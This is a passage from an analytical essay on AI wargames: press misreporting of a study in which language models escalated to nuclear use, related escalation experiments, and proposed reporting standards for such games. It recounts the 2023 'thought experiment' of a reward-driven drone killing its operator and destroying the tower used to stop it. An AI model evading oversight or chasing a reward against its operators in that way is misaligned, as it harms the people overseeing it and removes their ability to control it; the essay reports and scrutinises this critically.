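The scenarios also pushed in this direction. Twelve of the games had a deadline. In one scenario, the model is told that its opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack and that success requires "decisive nuclear action" first. Another says that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. GPT-5.2 made a move at 450 or above in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines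 from the rest of the scenarios.

Nuclear use or a strategic threat (a move at 450 or above) also occurred in eight of the nine games without a deadline. The only game without such a move was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. The scenarios without deadlines included other dangers, such as allies who would defect if the player backed down.

Payne also writes in the paper that twenty-one games can reveal major patterns but are too few to establish robust statistical confidence in all the findings, that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

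### How the figure traveled

Payne published an essay about the study on the same day as the paper, February 17, 2026. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he calls the results "sobering" and nuclear use "near-universal". Journalists quoted these phrases far more often than the list of the study's limitations.

One number changed between the paper and the essay. In the paper, opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level moves, which include mere signals, and after 18 percent of moves at 450 or above. (An appendix gives 14 percent for the second figure, based on 28 cases.) In the essay, Payne wrote that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after tactical use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated the 25 percent for cases where an enemy had used nuclear weapons. The difference is small, but it shows that an author's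 own summary can introduce a mistake, which reporters who rely on it will repeat.

The 95 percent figure changed more in news coverage. Tom's Guide ran the headline "We're doomed: AIs launch nukes 95% of the time", which sounds as if the models attack on nearly every occasion. The Finnish news outlet Verkkouutiset reported in *Tekoälymallit eskaloivat kriisien simulaatiot ydinsodiksi* that the models escalated crises to nuclear war in about 95 percent of scenarios. Battlefield nuclear strikes arguably count as nuclear war, but only three moves reached what Payne calls full strategic nuclear war, and only one of those was a model's choice.

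The phrase "nuclear war" also appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The title of the entry, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), makes clear that the scenarios were simulated. The entry's summary, which the site marks as AI-generated, credits the study to King's College London "and other institutions", although Payne is the only author.

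Other versions changed what the models had been doing. Slashdot summarized a New Scientist report under the headline *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, but the models played the leaders and ordered the strikes themselves. The difference matters because a real government might plausibly use AI systems for recommendations. Axios' phrase "really likes" attributes a taste to the models, while Payne reports that GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

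The clearest error concerns the accidents that Payne built into the game. In 18 of the 21 games, the software pushed at least one move higher than a model had chosen. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly attributed this to the models, reporting that they chose actions beyond what they had reasoned was appropriate.

Tom's Guide made a similar mistake with a quotation in which Gemini predicted that its opponent would probably stick to conventional forces. The article presented the prediction as Gemini's reason for escalating, but Payne's essay quotes it as an example of a disastrous misjudgment, made shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

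King's College London was more cautious than the press about its own professor's work. Its *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to signals and threats rather than nuclear use. This matches the second row of the table, though the headline doesn't mention that the figure refers to both sides. Panda and Reddie, who credit Payne with more caution than most of the headlines, also made a mistake here. They write that at least one side signaled in 95 percent of games, but at least one side did so in all of them.

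Some journalists covered the games accurately, though others wrote shorter and more alarming versions. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the rate, 20 of 21 matches, in its headline and explains that two of the three strategic strikes were accidents.

The story probably spread further because, in the same week, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was demanding that Anthropic give the military unrestricted access to Claude. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* and an article in Tom's Guide covered the study and the dispute together. Payne had tested how the models play a national leader in an invented crisis, but readers could easily take the study as evidence about what the Pentagon would do with Claude.

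### Why did the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie object to two conclusions that commentators drew from such experiments. Some took them as proof that AI in military systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation, and others as a sign that cheap automated games could replace human ones. Panda and Reddie argue that both conclusions rest on a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people think under pressure, and a game between language models has no human players.

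They also aren't surprised that the models escalate. Classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats, commitment and resolve, and far less has been written about calming a crisis, so models trained on this literature learn from many more examples of escalatory reasoning than of de-escalation. Payne raises a similar possibility about Cold War texts that treat tactical weapons as usable.

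The literature can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game and behaved very differently once there was a deadline. Panda and Reddie could reply that a deadline brings out reasoning the model learned from those books. In that case, the game and the training would both matter, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a different game, in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling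 the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. If so, Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, generalizes from one way of building such a game. But League and Dawson caution that they ran each version only a few times. Their players also invented their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

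League and Dawson's account in War on the Rocks also shows how a search for a striking result works. They expected escalation, didn't get it, and changed the game twice until they did. The third version alone would have looked like another AI game that ended in nuclear war, but they reported all three, which gives readers a hypothesis worth testing. Someone could run Payne's game and theirs with and without an explicit objective, and with and without a menu of moves, changing one thing at a time.

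### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human giving final approval for each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, and it killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused permission. When the trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

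News outlets around the world reported this in early June as a simulation that had happened. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

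He has a point about plausibility, since engineers have long known that a system rewarded for one narrow result may pursue it in ways that nobody wanted. But a thought experiment can only show that a danger follows from certain assumptions, while a simulation would have shown that an actual program behaved this way. If someone in the audience had asked which software was used, when the test took place and who recorded it, nobody could have answered, because there was no test.

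Games with human players can cause the same confusion. A journalist who writes that "in a RAND simulation, AI agents took over" would be describing an event the scenario's writers imagined, much as someone imagined the drone.

### The case for vivid stories

People who run these games want them to be memorable, with good reason. An official who fails to stop an AI race in a game will probably remember it longer than a report that makes the same argument. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that players of the online version of Intelligence Rising tend to lose interest or work on their emails, while the in-person game holds their attention. He wants members of the Trump administration to play so that they see the need for some coordination on AI development.

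Invented stories can also lead to real precautions. In 1983, President Reagan watched the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen. A week later, the general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In 1984, Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film led Reagan to ask people who could check the computers, but it wasn't itself evidence of the problem.

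Vividness also distorts what people worry about. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate the frequency of deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and floods, and to underestimate deaths from quieter ones, such as diabetes and asthma. Stories from AI games could similarly lead planners to prepare for a machine that launches missiles and neglect less dramatic failures.

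Payne's study is an example of this risk. According to Verkkouutiset, he wrote that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but that understanding how these models reason becomes more important as they begin to support strategists' decisions. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Common Dreams quotes from New Scientist, thinks military planners may be more tempted to rely on AI when they have very little time. No human took part in Payne's games, so they couldn't test whether an officer with ten minutes to decide would notice that an AI system's advice is too aggressive.

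## Standards for documenting games and stating their limits

Payne voluntarily published the code and results of his nuclear games, so anyone can check the headlines about them. Organizers of games about AI choose what to publish, and nobody appears to have written a reporting standard for such games. The closest guidance comes from armed forces, and most of it is optional.

### What military handbooks ask for

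In its wargaming handbook, NATO describes the contents of a report in some detail. Staff at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, wrote the handbook for beginners, and a disclaimer makes clear that it isn't an official NATO publication. After an analytical game, they want analysts to:

- state whether the game achieved its aim and objectives, with evidence
- describe the main themes
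- show patterns in diagrams, such as a tree of common decisions and their consequences
- recommend further analysis, such as a computer simulation to test whether the players' actions were feasible
- criticize the game's design, so that readers can judge how much confidence the findings deserve

For each theme, NATO suggests four steps: observation, discussion, conclusion and recommendation. In the invented shutdown run, the observation would be that the US team ordered the data centers offline at 2:20. The discussion would add that one player wanted to stop the attack, another wanted to buy time, and several hospitals lost their patient records. The analysts might conclude that nobody in the room had thought about who depends on data centers, and recommend that the government draw up a list.

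Separating the steps lets a reader accept the observation but reject the recommendation. However, the hospitals lost their records only because the facilitator ruled that they did, and the format has no step for recording that. The critique of the design may mention the ruling at the end of the report, where few readers will connect it with the hospitals. Adding a fifth line under each theme, on what in the game could have produced the result, would solve this.

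Making recommendations straight after a game also fits badly with the limits the same handbook describes. The handbook says that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, and that their insights become conclusions only through further analysis. It advises using games early in a study and generally not as the last step. On this advice, recommendations like those RAND drew from seven Societal Warfare games should wait for other evidence.

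NATO also considers a record of each ruling and the reasoning behind it critical to every wargame. The Intelligence Rising paper includes no such record, although the game's facilitators decided whether attacks succeeded. A NATO research group, SAS-139, has reported on the validity of analytical games, which means roughly whether a game can show what people take it to show. Its report is research and is not binding either.

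The Chiefs of Staff, who head the British armed forces, instructed the UK Ministry of Defence to issue its 2017 wargaming handbook. This gives it more official weight than NATO's handbook, but the ministry describes it as an introduction, not a checklist. It lists the parts of a wargame: aims, setting and scenario, players, simulation, rules and adjudication, data and sources, supporting experts, and analysis. A report could describe each of these. Organizers of AI games would probably find "data and sources" the hardest, because they would have to explain where the game's numbers come from, such as the odds that a cyberattack works.

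The most useful rule is in *Analysis*, a web page on seminar wargames (games played mainly by discussion). It ties the amount of data collection and analysis to how people will use the results. A game meant only to leave players with memories, as in team building, may need little analysis. If people outside the game will use the results, for example as evidence that a plan is good or bad, the organizers should collect and analyze substantial data.

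Under this rule, a game labeled as a teaching exercise still needs proper records once somebody wants to publish a lesson from it. The data can't be collected afterward, so organizers who might want to publish have to decide before the first run whether to keep records.

These standards all rely on organizers' goodwill. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) therefore proposes an independent review board with real powers, which would examine the objectives, assumptions, scenario, design, adjudication, data collection and analysis. Under the proposal, the sponsor could play the enemy, but couldn't play its own side or adjudicate. If an AI company paid for a game, its staff could play a rival company or a hostile government, but they couldn't decide whether the company's safety measures had worked. A board that sees the design before play can object while there is still time to change it,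 which peer reviewers of a finished paper can't do.

### What happened to the advice at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has plenty of such advice, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the results. For *Defense Analysis* (2023), GAO looked at more than 50 organizations that sponsor, run or know about the department's wargames. Officials named ten sets of guidance in use, and GAO found 13 principles common to all ten, covering design, play, and documentation and analysis.

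Records of wargames were still poor despite agreement on principles. The department set up a central repository for wargames after 2015, but most organizations don't have to contribute to it. Officials complained that it had no consistent reporting standards and was hard to navigate. Several didn't know it existed, and others thought nobody maintained it anymore. GAO concluded that some results were never recorded and that others stayed inside the organization that ran the game. As a result, designers couldn't learn from earlier games, and officials had trouble comparing games about the same scenario or adversary.

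The one exception is that when the department's Wargaming Incentive Fund pays for a game, the sponsor has to upload information about it. Foundations and governments that pay for AI games could set the same condition, which would probably achieve more than writing another handbook.

Officials also told GAO how money and rank can bias a game. Wargamers inside the department may want to avoid results that embarrass their superiors, and contractors may want to please a client who could hire them again. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was also selling. Some officials preferred government-owned software because they could see how the game worked. An AI game raises the same concerns if a technology company sponsors it or if it runs on one company's models.

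GAO recommended that the department set requirements or standards for reporting wargame data, and the department agreed. As of December 2025, according to GAO, this recommendation was still open, and the department had given no update on a study it had funded to prepare its response. Six of the other nine recommendations were also open. The Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force had carried out the remaining three, which concerned training and qualifications.

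Shared records still wouldn't settle how to interpret a game. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* quotes Becca Wasser, head of the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. She said that participants in the same game come away with different lessons and that users should always pair a game's results with additional research. Reports usually print a single list of lessons, so readers can't see where the participants disagreed.

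### What researchers propose

Academic proposals focus on matching a game's design to its purpose. Elizabeth Bartels's dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), distinguishes between games that explore how a system works, games that compare play under different conditions, games that generate new ideas and games that evaluate a proposed solution. A game's purpose determines which flaws matter. For example, RAND's small changes to Robot Insurgency did little harm because the aim was to discover what players would ask for. If RAND had been comparing two versions of the scenario, the same changes could have invalidated the comparison.

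*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2022) advises political scientists on recruiting players, reducing bias and deciding how far results apply beyond the game, and recommends studying the archives of old games. Pauly had already used declassified records of American games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s to study how willing strategists were to use nuclear weapons. The records weren't made for him, and he could do the study only because somebody had kept them. Someone may want to study today's AI games in the same way in 30 years, so the notes are worth keeping even if nobody publishes them now.

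League and Dawson make the most demanding proposal, in an article in War on the Rocks. They reviewed wargames presented as analytic and found that most hadn't adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control baselines. A control baseline is a set of runs without the feature under study, which shows what players would have done anyway. By "analytic" they mean games that work like scientific experiments, so their criticism doesn't apply to teaching or exploratory games.

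Meeting these demands with human players takes many people and a lot of time. Suppose the institute wants to know whether naming the attacker changes how often groups order a shutdown, and the true rates are 50 percent and 75 percent. It would need about 58 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 13 players per run, that means about 1,500 people. RAND played 52 runs in the year before its first report, so the institute would need more than two years at that pace. Detecting a much larger difference, 25 percent against 75 percent, would still take about 15 runs of each version. League and Dawson acknowledge that the full set of experiments would be too large even for a well-funded game with human players.

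Games with AI players are much easier to repeat, since software can play hundreds in a few hours. But more games reduce only the error due to chance. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. If the games count as independent, Payne's result of 20 games out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 76 percent to almost 100 percent. With 950 out of 1,000, the range would shrink to about 94 to 96 percent. Either way, the figure would describe models playing under rules that reward the more extreme action. Finding systematic errors requires changing the rules, the models and the prompts, one at a time.

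The two sources disagree about whether games like Payne's are wargames. NATO's definition requires people to make the decisions, so a game between language models is a computer-assisted analysis and falls outside the handbook. League and Dawson want the definition to include any decision-maker, because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make strategic decisions in the future. A reporting standard for AI games doesn't have to settle this, since readers need much the same information either way.

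### A field that has reporting rules

Researchers who study medical simulation, in which doctors and nurses practice on mannequins or actors, had a similar problem with incomplete reports. *Reporting Guidelines for Health Care Simulation Research* (Cheng et al., 2016) extended two checklists that many medical journals already used, CONSORT for randomized trials and STROBE for observational studies. Cheng and colleagues surveyed experts, held a consensus meeting, and added instructions about simulation to 11 CONSORT items and 10 STROBE items. Four simulation journals published the guidelines.

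Several of the additions would suit AI games with hardly any changes. Authors should:

- use the word "simulation" or "simulated" in the abstract or keywords
- report how much experience participants had with simulation
- discuss the limitations of simulation specifically
- explain how far results from simulated patients apply to real ones
- name the brand of simulator and disclose any financial interest in it

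The first addition takes almost no effort and would make a search engine or an AI assistant less likely to present an invented cyberattack as real.

Checklists improve reports only modestly. Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012), in a Cochrane review of the CONSORT checklist, found that journals that endorsed it published somewhat more complete reports of trials, though many reports still lacked important details. Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) tested a checklist for animal research in a randomized trial at *PLOS ONE*. Authors in one group had to submit the completed checklist with their manuscript, but no paper in either group complied with it fully.

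After authors fill in a form, somebody has to compare it with the report and send the report back if something is missing. Journal editors can do this, but many accounts of AI games appear on the organizers' own websites. RAND's reviewers could do it for RAND's reports, and funders could withhold the last payment until the list of runs is public. Journalists have no such power, but they can ask how many times the game was played and what happened in the other runs.

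### A checklist for AI games

The advice in these sources fits on one page. A report on an AI game should give:

1. The purpose: which question the organizers wanted to answer, and whether they meant to teach, explore or compare.
2. The scenario text: everything the players read or heard, including any options the staff offered them.
3. The rules: how somebody decided what actions brought about, with a log of the facilitator's rulings and reasons.
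4. The players: their backgrounds, how the organizers recruited them, and whether they had played before.
5. Changes between runs, with the run in which each change began.
6. The recording method: who took notes, in what form, and which runs have no notes.
7. Who analyzed the records, and whether the same people designed or led the game.
8. Contrary cases: the runs and remarks that don't fit each finding.
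9. All the runs, including those that the organizers abandoned, excluded or haven't published.
10. The funding: who paid, and whether they could change the report.
11. The claims that the game can't support, in the summary as well as in the main text.

The complete list of runs matters most for organizations that have played many games. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950 that people at the US Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many different ways that nothing in the real war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks near its end. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes him to show what wargames can achieve. His remark is good evidence that wargames prepare people but little evidence that they can predict, because officers who play enough different wars will play one that resembles the real one. Only a list of all the games would show how many went differently.

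The last item should include the effects of play itself. League and Dawson point out that games give players a strong bias toward action. People who have set aside an afternoon for a crisis game rarely decide to wait and see, though real governments often do.

The table below applies the checklist to four published accounts. It leaves out funding, which helps readers understand the organizers' interests but doesn't help them trace a claim back to play. The Adler column covers the short version of his essay on LessWrong.

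| Item | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency | Adler's essay | Payne's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teaching and exploration | To find issues, capabilities and playbooks | To describe one player's experience | To study how AI models reason in nuclear crises |
| Scenario text | Described | Outline, without the staff's options | Based on *AI 2027*, which is public | Published |
| Rules | Main rules, but no log of rulings | Two fixed turns, no adjudication of advice | A few, such as the dice roll | Published as code |
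| Players | Type of group | Backgrounds for each run | Some of the roles | Three named models |
| Changes between runs | Some described | Mentioned, but not listed | One run only | Differences between scenarios described |
| Recording | Forms for 17 of 43 games, otherwise client reports and memory | Notetakers | A player's own account | Saved by software |
| Who analyzed | Three facilitators, led by a fourth author | Analysts who watched the runs, number not given | Adler, who played the AI | Payne, who also designed the game |
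| Contrary cases | Some, without exact numbers | Some disagreements among players | One run only | The one game without a move at 450 or above |
| All runs | 43 listed, but not the excluded games | All four of this scenario, but few of the series | One of an unstated number | All 21 |
| Unsupported claims | General warning | Calls itself an initial view | Notes that his plans were worse than a real superintelligence's | Small sample, artificial scenarios, newer models may differ |

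Payne's study has the fewest gaps, partly because the game ran on a computer, which saves every move automatically. Someone who leads a discussion in a conference room has to pay a person to record it. Still, several gaps in the other columns would be easy to fill, such as RAND's changes between runs or the number of games the Intelligence Rising team excluded. Adler could add a sentence on how many other groups have played the same exercise and how those runs ended, if the AI Futures Project gave him that information.

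Ranking the four accounts by their number of complete entries would be a mistake. Payne's documentation doesn't make his rules a better model of a nuclear crisis. It also didn't stop the press from misreporting his results, because reporters on a deadline rarely read an appendix. A documentation standard can't prevent mistaken headlines, though it can make it possible to correct them.

Adler's essay describes what one run was like for one player. He doesn't claim to have measured anything, so it would also be unfair to treat the essay as a failed research report.

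### Objections, and requirements that depend on the claim

People who run games have good reasons to resist a documentation standard, most obviously the staff time it requires. Some items take little work, because organizers already have the scenario text, know who paid, and can list their runs in an hour. Others need extra staff. For analytical games, NATO recommends at least one or two analysts for each team of players, so a game with four teams would need four to eight people who only collect data. That is hard to justify for an afternoon game with 12 players.

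Secrecy is a harder problem, because some scenarios contain classified information or details that could help an attacker. Publishing a scenario also spoils it for later players. Robot Insurgency, for example, would hardly work with people who already know that AI agents are behind the cyberattack. Organizers could publish the text once they stop using it. Until then, they could show it to an outside reviewer who confirms in print that the report describes it fairly. If they must withhold something permanently, they can state what kind of information is missing and why.

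Withholding everything also has drawbacks. The UK Ministry of Defence says that wargames became formulaic and narrow during the Cold War, and that their findings were seldom released, either for political reasons or because they were classified. The ministry doesn't claim that secrecy caused the decline, but outsiders who never saw the findings could hardly point out that the scenarios had become too narrow.

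Documentation can also make players less candid. NATO warns that some players already refuse to make any decision in a wargame because they fear others will judge them for a wrong one. A public log of who proposed what would make this worse. The checklist doesn't call for one, only for a description of how the organizers kept their notes.

When a non-attribution rule keeps the notes private, readers have to trust the organizers' account of them. An outside reviewer who signs the same rule as the players could check a random sample of findings against the notes and publish only how many had support.

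The most fundamental objection to a standard is that it would force exploratory games to be run like experiments. Pentagon officials told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach to wargames would be overly limiting. NATO's handbook similarly warns that trying to get numbers out of a wargame can distract from the players' decisions, which are the reason to hold it. An institute that has to report error estimates may well drop open questions in favor of ones whose answers it can count.

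This is a strong argument against applying League and Dawson's demands to every game, but a weak one against documentation. Historians cite their sources even though they can't rerun a war. NATO is right that no two wargames will be exactly alike, because the players make different decisions each time. Another team can still give the same scenario and rules to new players and see whether similar ideas come up, but only if somebody has published them.

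A reasonable compromise is to require more documentation for stronger claims:

- For a story about one run, the writer should make clear that it was a game, explain who set the starting conditions, and say how many other runs there have been.
- For a claim that players raised an idea or asked for something, readers also need the scenario text, the players' backgrounds, and a note on whether the facilitator or a briefing had brought the subject up.
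- For a claim that something happened in most runs, or in none, they need a definition written before play, a list of all the runs, and the changes between them.
- For a claim that one thing caused another, they need control runs, an estimate of the error, and analysts who didn't design the game.

Claims about what real governments or companies will do need evidence from outside the game, however well the organizers document it.

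Under this scheme, organizers could call their game exploratory, skip the demanding record-keeping, and then publish findings that sound like the results of an experiment. The rule in *Analysis* closes this loophole because it depends on how people use the results, not on what the organizers called the game. The requirements should therefore apply to each sentence in the report.

Researchers who lack the evidence for a claim can make a weaker one. The claim "No team ever delayed" requires a definition of delay and a reliable record of every game. Without collecting more data, the Intelligence Rising team could have written "None of the three facilitators remembers a team that delayed," which requires only the facilitators' recollections. This would also have told readers how the team knew.
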